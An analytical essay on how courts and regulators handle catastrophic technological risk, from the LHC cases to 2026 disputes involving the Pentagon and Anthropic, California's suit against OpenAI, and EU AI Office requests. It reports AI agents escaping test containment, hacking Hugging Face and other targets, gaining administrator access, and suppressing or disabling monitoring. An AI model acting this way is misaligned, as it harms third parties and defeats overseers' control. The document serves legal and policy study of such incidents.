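Completely independent assessors can make mistakes too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for very small risks. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving the probability on the condition that the calculation and everything behind it are sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that people actually care about is then

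P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, and there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the catastrophe is still unlikely, say one in a thousand. The two parts of the sum are:

- Argument sound: one in a billion × 999 in a thousand, or almost exactly one in a billion.
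- Argument flawed: one in a thousand × one in a thousand, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second line. If the experts improved their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in any human argument is far higher than that.

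A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. Physicists also make serious errors when lives are at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left a reaction of one form of lithium out of their model, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

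The formula's result depends on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. The example puts that chance at one in a thousand, but at one in a million the total risk would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC nobody has much idea what the number is. The Brookhaven collider gives some reason to think it can be very low. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not overturn the conclusion.

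Other objections are weaker. Extra uncertainty could lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can hardly fall any further. A critic might also say that the method would forbid dropping a pencil, since no argument that this is safe is perfect. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Assessors can reduce the problem, though never remove it, by adding independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did, to praise from Ord and colleagues.

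They nevertheless concluded that the 2008 report should not be the last word. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from running the collider, a limit that is itself a value judgement. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low.

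### Examining the assessors

The formula gives a judge a reason to look at how reliable the experts are, and Johnson builds a legal test on this idea. He first asks whether an American court could stop a machine merely because it might be dangerous. Such orders are rare, but he finds a good precedent from 1946. A coal company was removing the pillars that held up its mine, under a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge thought a landslide onto a passing train was too unlikely to justify an order. The appeals court reversed him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

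Courts' usual tools then fail. When experts disagree, an American judge asks whether their theories are testable and whether their field generally accepts them. Here, a test that proved the critics right would destroy the Earth. Relying on general acceptance is circular, because the complaint is that the whole field has misjudged its own experiment. Cost-benefit analysis also fails, because the result depends on guesses. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated that the Brookhaven collider would cost society $100 million more than it was worth, after putting a price of $600 trillion on human extinction. Johnson changed a few of Posner's guesses to others that were just as plausible and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

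Johnson therefore proposes that a judge leave the physics alone and examine the people and how they work. The court would make four inquiries:

- **Is the underlying theory settled?** In 1999, physicists argued that no foreseeable accelerator could make black holes. By 2003, they were arguing that any black holes would evaporate. In 2008, the final safeguard was a set of white dwarf stars.
- **How likely are ordinary mistakes?** The last step of the argument relied on eight white dwarfs, and the data for five of them came from a single paper.
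- **Could the group have deceived itself without meaning to?** Johnson points to CERN's dependence on the LHC, the tight community of particle physicists and the contempt that some of them showed for critics.
- **Did the assessors have something to gain?** This covers affiliations and also careers, since a physicist who raised doubts risked ridicule if nothing happened.

Judges are used to such questions. They can force people to hand over documents and testify under oath, which would reveal, for example, whether physicists had doubts they hadn't made public. Johnson thought CERN looked bad on a first examination, but he also thought a disaster very unlikely, and he left the decision on an injunction to a judge with all the evidence.

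His test measures whether assurances deserve trust, not whether the machine is dangerous, since a close-knit group with a lot to lose can still be right. Almost any large laboratory would do badly on the third and fourth inquiries, because most of the people who understand a new technology work on it. Johnson himself worries that objectors could use the courts to halt any project too complicated for a layperson to follow. The test seems better suited to deciding whether a project needs a fresh safety review than whether to ban it. Kent, for example, wanted people without a stake in the experiment to join the debate, and society to agree on an acceptable risk beforehand. Francesco Calogero, another physicist, proposed that one team assess the risk objectively while a second tried to show that the experiment was dangerous.

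Johnson named AI among the technologies that might one day lead to such a case. His inquiries would apply well to an AI developer because its own staff do much of the safety testing and its business depends on the results. But a plaintiff would have to overcome the obstacles that stopped Wagner.

### Deferring to an agency

A judge who can't assess a technical risk can also defer to a public body that has already done so. The leading American case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), which Gillmor cited on a different point, the purpose of NEPA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its boards that license nuclear plants to assume that waste in permanent storage would stay buried and have no effect on the environment. No permanent store existed, and the Commission admitted that the assumption was uncertain. An environmental group challenged the rule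 and an appeals court struck it down, but the Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

The justices asked whether the Commission had considered the uncertainty, disclosed it and made a reasoned choice for the limited purpose at hand, and they found that it had. They did not decide whether the waste would stay put. They wrote that a court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but it left deference to their factual and technical findings in place.

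Even under this kind of deference, an agency that hid the uncertainty or gave no reasons could lose in court. Such deference requires an agency that had the authority to decide, examined the risk and published its reasoning for others to challenge. No regulator had licensed the collider, and the court in North Rhine-Westphalia relied on the operator's own reports. Frontier AI models need no federal licence comparable to a nuclear plant's, so an American judge who wanted to defer on whether a model was safe to release might have only the developer's tests to rely on.

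### Two courts on the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 judges had to decide how far to defer to the Defense Department, which had designated the frontier developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk reports that the label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), traces the dispute to the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

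The department made two designations, each under a different statute. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that one statute lets a company challenge a designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic did so on 9 March and challenged the other designation before a trial court in California. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) stated that it received the department's formal determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March, ten days after filing its challenge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, had set out its reasons publicly before anyone went to court.

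On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation before her in a 43-page ruling that *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes as critical of the Pentagon. On 8 April three judges in Washington refused to pause the other designation. They weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict, and ruled for the government. But they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they sped up the case, according to *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Bloomberg, 2026).

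At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had a legal duty to try something less drastic first, such as no longer buying Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. The judges were unconvinced, going by Bloomberg's headline, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

In August the California court ruled for Anthropic again. It found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The government told the Washington judges that this ruling did not affect their case, because the two designations were separate actions under different statutes, as MLex reported in *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September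 the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the designation before it, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

The two rulings concern separate designations, so both can stand. The courts also faced different questions. The California court could decide the case by asking why officials had acted, and could find retaliation without judging how dangerous a supplier is. Johnson recommends that courts examine physicists in much the same way. The Washington court was reviewing a national security judgement, and American judges have long been reluctant to overrule the government on such matters.

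Deference is harder to justify here than in *Baltimore Gas*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was judging plants that other people wanted to build, whereas the Pentagon was judging a supplier that had just refused its terms. But the Pentagon knows its own needs better than a judge does, and a military that depends on software has reason to care who can change it. The case is also weak evidence of how a court would treat a catastrophic-risk claim, since the danger in dispute was a supplier's power over its customer.

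The Next Web also reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

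## California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a judge a better chance to examine a dangerous experiment than the collider cases did. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company because AI agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face in July. An agent is software in which an AI model uses tools and acts with little human direction. The attack has already happened, unlike the disaster Wagner feared, and Bonta doesn't have to show that it injured him because he is suing on behalf of the people of California.

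### What happened in July

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI admits that while it was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in an environment that should have kept them off the internet, agents running on those models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

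The state says the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents were apparently trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

It is less clear what OpenAI knew at the time. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relays the company's account that it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Bonta alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out and were misusing other organisations' resources. Even OpenAI's account is awkward for the company, because it means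 that hundreds of its agents attacked another company and nobody at OpenAI noticed.

### The safety law that did not apply

California already had a frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model it releases, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how it assesses catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against employees who report dangers.

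The company also has to report any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office collects the reports but can't punish anyone. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but otherwise only the attorney general can sue over a breach, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

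The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

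A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading the control of its developer or user.

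The attack on Hugging Face was an autonomous cyberattack by models that had evaded control. The state nevertheless said that it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state's position is easy to understand under the first three headings, because no injuries were reported and access to five datasets falls far short of a billion dollars of damage.

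Whether the fourth heading applies is more debatable. Applying it means deciding whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely got past its controls, and whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes those judgements first, because it chooses whether to file a report. A company that thinks its models are fairly safe will therefore tend to report less, even if it is wrong.

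Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Wiener has a point, since the bill covered incidents in which nobody was hurt, and a safety authority wants to hear about near misses. But OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack had raised the risk of anything so serious.

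The gap concerns only incident reports. SB 53's ban on misleading statements and its requirement that a company follow its own framework apply even without an incident. The two statutes that Bonta cites on the cover of his complaint are much broader and older than SB 53, and the nuisance provision dates from 1872.

### From a subpoena to a lawsuit

Other states acted before California did. Fifteen of them demanded an explanation from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later Alabama, one of the fifteen, announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

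California opened its formal investigation in September. Attorney General Rob Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring the year before, under an agreement that included security commitments, and he said his office had been involved with the incident from the start, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His office served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

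An investigative subpoena lets the state demand documents and testimony before any lawsuit. It covers the first of Bovens's three stages, informing. It doesn't let the attorney general punish the company for what the documents reveal, and he needs a judge to enforce the subpoena if the company resists.

Bonta says OpenAI gave him very little. According to the complaint, the company sent publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (CyberScoop, 2026) presents obstruction of the investigation as the main charge. But OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports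 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the state's count as reported by Xinhua. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had made about a third of them public. They may not, because "loss of control" could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one breaking into a hospital. Bonta would need details of the incidents to tell, and he says OpenAI withheld them.

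He sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. Suing is also a way to investigate, because in a lawsuit the state can question employees under oath and ask the judge to penalise a refusal. OpenAI benefits too, because it can ask the judge to narrow demands that are too broad and can reply to the allegations. The state then has to defend them, which brings the process to the debating stage.

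### Who else could sue

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, before the state did. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

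LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Bonta makes a weaker accusation, that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, which could also mean incompetence and is easier to prove.

LASST may also struggle to show standing. Since 2004, a private party that sues under California's Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property. The state's supreme court relaxed this requirement in 2023, when it allowed a doctors' association to count as a loss the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy. If LASST relies on that statute, it will probably need a similar argument. Hugging Face would not have this problem, because the agents broke into its systems, but it does not appear to have sued.

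A victim can have good reasons not to sue. Lawsuits are expensive, and Hugging Face works in the same industry as OpenAI. This is one reason to let a public official sue, though an elected politician then decides which AI companies to take to court. Bonta presumably expected voters to read his announcement, titled *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

### What the state alleges and what it wants

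The complaint is based on California's Unfair Competition Law and the doctrine of public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it violates another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle count. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state needs to show only that members of the public were likely to be misled, even if nobody was. Public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river.

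OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. It had also assured people that experimental tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. Bonta alleges that these statements misled people, that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

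Besides the Hugging Face attack, Bonta lists unauthorised access to, or attacks on, code databases that many applications depend on, public information websites, and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. In another episode, agents obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

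The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it is linked to, plus up to 100 unnamed parties whom the state could identify later. California has mostly avoided the problem of many hands by treating the organisation as a single actor. Florida's Attorney General, by contrast, wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable in a separate suit brought in June over harms from ChatGPT. That suit also pleads public nuisance.

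California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants the company to repay money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the violations and pay civil penalties. Xinhua reports a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which seems small for a company like OpenAI. If the court counted 80 incidents as violations by each of two defendants, the total would be $400,000.

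But courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting each misleading communication as a separate violation. If a court counted every user who read a false assurance from OpenAI as a separate violation, the deception claim could cost the company far more than the attack itself.

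OpenAI replied that Bonta is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The company had already promised better safeguards in August, including more isolated test environments, less internet access and more computing power for monitoring.

### Questions a judge can handle

Most of what Bonta has to prove about July is the kind of thing courts routinely decide. To decide whether OpenAI misled people, a judge would compare its statements with its records. The judge could check the claim of "constant oversight" by using logs to see whether anybody was watching. "Robust" is harder to check, because courts often treat a company's vague praise of its own product as advertising that no sensible person relies on. Disclosing 27 incidents is deceptive only if OpenAI implied that there were no others.

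*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) leads with Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta supports this partly with OpenAI's own warnings, over nearly a decade, about cyberattacks by AI. Those warnings are weak evidence, because a company can foresee AI hacking in general without foreseeing that a particular test will go wrong. The alleged signs in the weeks before the attack are much better evidence. If employees saw agents using outside computers in early July and let the tests continue, a judge could conclude, without any theory of AI, that they should have expected worse.

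Using OpenAI's warnings against it may discourage other companies from publishing research on how their models misbehave, since prosecutors could use that research as evidence. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He also cites its research finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. A court could reduce this deterrent effect by counting honest disclosure in the developer's favour when it sets penalties.

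The judge would also have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Bonta complains that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it tests models. Testers have a reason to do this, since they have to let a model try to hack to find out how well it can. But without those safeguards, only the test environment and the people monitoring it can contain the model, so they need to be very good at it.

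OpenAI's point about other labs has some support. According to CyberScoop, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Yet American courts have long refused to treat common practice as a complete defence. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. They had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and neither did most tugs, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

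A judge can apply that rule without being an expert on AI, and can ask whether the other labs were careless too. This makes the rule a useful check on the normalization of deviance.

### How dangerous are the models?

Reasonable care does depend partly on how dangerous the thing is. Hand put the relation into a formula in a later case, in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

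where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. California judges wouldn't simply plug numbers into this to decide Bonta's claims, but it shows when they would need to know how dangerous the models are.

In an invented example, closer monitoring of a test costs $1 million. Without it, there is a one in ten chance that agents escape and do $50 million of damage, so the expected loss is $5 million. Skipping the monitoring is therefore careless, and the judge can say so without deciding whether AI could ever kill anyone.

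Suppose the state wants OpenAI to abandon a whole line of testing, at a cost of $2 billion. Preventing ordinary break-ins can't justify that cost, but preventing a $5 trillion disaster could. If the chance of the disaster were one in 1,000, the expected loss would be $5 billion. At one in 10,000, it would be only $500 million, and the order would cost more than it saved. Nobody can currently measure such a probability to within a factor of ten, and Posner's calculations for the Brookhaven collider had the same weakness.

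How much the judge needs to know about the models depends on which claim succeeds and what the state asks for. The judge needs to know very little about them to decide the deception claim. If OpenAI said it watched its tests constantly and it didn't, the statement was false no matter how dangerous the models were. A judge could order the company to stop making such statements, or to do what it had promised, and would only be holding OpenAI to standards it chose for itself.

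The nuisance claim needs much more because it must show a threat to the community, and the loss of five datasets at one company is private. Bonta therefore points to possible future harms. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports his warning that agents could interfere with "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions". In the complaint, the state goes as far as a catastrophic-risk claim, suggesting that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk and quoting current and former OpenAI employees on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

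Bonta has a good reason to quote OpenAI's own people. Judges find it hard to choose between rival experts, and the choice is easier when the defendant's staff give the same warning. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) also quotes the company's concession that, without sufficient safeguards, its models "can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems". The two sides therefore more or less agree that the models can hack, but disagree about whether OpenAI's safeguards now contain them. The employees' warning covers far more than hacking, though, and it is a sincere opinion rather than a measurement.

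Precedent is mixed on whether public nuisance law covers a case like this. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld most of a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier, knowing it was poisonous. They eventually settled for $305 million. The ruling helps Bonta, who also alleges knowing conduct, but the toxicity of lead was settled science and the paint was still on the walls. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a nuisance judgment over opioids, saying that the doctrine did not extend to a manufacturer's marketing and sale of a lawful product. California's courts don't have to follow Oklahoma, but OpenAI's lawyers will surely cite the case.

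Courts don't usually issue an injunction to punish past conduct that is unlikely to recur, and OpenAI says it has fixed its test environments. To win more than penalties, Bonta will probably have to show that the danger continues. The October report about agents that could disable monitoring helps him because it came after the promised improvements. If he succeeds, the judge must decide what would be adequate, which will require more than the July logs, because someone must also assess how capable the next models will be and how much containment they need.

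To cope with this, judges can appoint a neutral expert or order a company to pay for an independent monitor who reports to the court. They can also order procedures and leave the technical standard to others, for example by requiring OpenAI to investigate every escape and tell the state within a fixed time. That would fill much of the gap in SB 53, though only for one developer. An order with a monitor would make the court look rather like a regulator, except that its powers would come from one company's past conduct and end with the case.

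OpenAI might instead argue that courts should stay out. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in a separate case reports that the company asked for dismissal because regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Judge Gillmor said something similar about the collider. The argument is much weaker against Bonta because California's legislature has already told courts to stop unfair and deceptive business practices and authorised the attorney general to ask them to. A judge could apply that law to rule that OpenAI misled the public without writing a policy on AI. The argument is stronger against a broad nuisance order, because the judge might effectively decide how much risk from AI development Californians should accept.

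No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. Companies often settle with attorneys general before trial, so a judge may never decide how dangerous OpenAI's models are. A settlement could give California money, regular reports and a monitor inside OpenAI. It would probably also let the company deny wrongdoing.

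## The EU AI Office's first demands for information

The AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, is the clearest example of a regulator with continuing powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during tests.

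### From a question to a recall

The rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The heaviest duties, in Article 55, fall on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, poses such a risk. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

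It now has four main powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out by article:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The documents are not enough, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
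| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a risk needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently, and had a chance to reply |

A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, whereas the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

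The Commission can fine a company for breaching its safety duties, refusing access to a model, or giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer. Before it orders anything under Article 93, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which is a legal version of Bovens's debating stage. The company can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding.

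A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say, but the company has to bring the case. In California, the attorney general had to sue OpenAI before anyone could punish it, and he still has to persuade a judge.

However, a developer doesn't need the Office's permission to release a model, whereas a power company needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to run a reactor. In September the EU was still working on a framework for testing models before release, according to Axios (2026). A recall would also remove a model only from the EU market. If a company kept running the model in a Californian data centre, the Commission could fine the company but could not switch the model off.

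On 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of recalls. He said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order". A recall is the harshest measure in the AI Act, and Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned one in connection with actual incidents.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* is consistent with that date. It quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first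 time that week. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* puts the first requests on 1 September. That can't be right, because Euractiv and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had reported them before then.

More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received a letter titled "Simple request for information". A company that ignores such a request gets another one, and if it doesn't answer that either, the Commission can fine it.

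Many of the questions concerned copyright. The Act obliges developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission wrote to those that had not done so or had ignored its informal enquiries. Developers of models with systemic risk got further questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stopped people, or AI, from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. In October she added that the security questions covered whether models ran in environments they could not break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

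OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the recipients in August. Virkkunen said that some developers had received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months, and in September the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported her saying that both companies and several unnamed Chinese companies had received binding requests. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates the requests about the summer's attacks to October. The Commission therefore seems to have moved from what looks like a general survey of the industry in August to the start of an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

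Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited by Constantin. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office then asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and security.

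A company can describe its most famous accident in great detail without answering the question about every case. California's attorney general had the same problem with OpenAI's public disclosures. A company also risks much less by leaving something out of a voluntary report, because the fines for incomplete or misleading information apply to answers to a formal request. Even a regulator that trusts a company therefore has reason to ask its questions formally.

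In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. Citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or January.

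### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The summer's attacks happened during tests, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as a test of the Act.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption plainly covers escaped agents. In remarks quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company put an agent into service when the agent escaped. The Act's definitions support him, because putting a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use as part of a business, and OpenAI did not supply its escaped agents to anyone. The exemption does leave out "testing in real-world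 conditions", but the Act defines this as trying a system out for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which describes a planned trial much better than an escape.

An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares a model's escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for a law about escapes, but it doesn't show that this Act applies, because a laboratory that leaks a virus hasn't put it on the market.

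The Commission has a better argument, which Stanciuc also reports from Bloomberg's sources. It could treat the attacks as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would add very little. On this reading, the Commission would be punishing OpenAI for failing to work out beforehand how dangerous the test was, not for running it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

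This argument also has a gap, because Article 55 binds the "provider" of a model, and a company becomes a provider by putting the model on the market. If it never does, the duty may never arise. A company that keeps its most dangerous model to itself would then have the fewest obligations, which is hard to defend when the danger is that the model escapes the company's control. SB 53 is weaker than the AI Act in most ways, but it explicitly requires large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally.

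A good reason to exempt tests is that developers might run fewer experiments without safeguards, and know less about their own models, if each one could bring a fine. This argument is strongest for tests that stay inside the laboratory.

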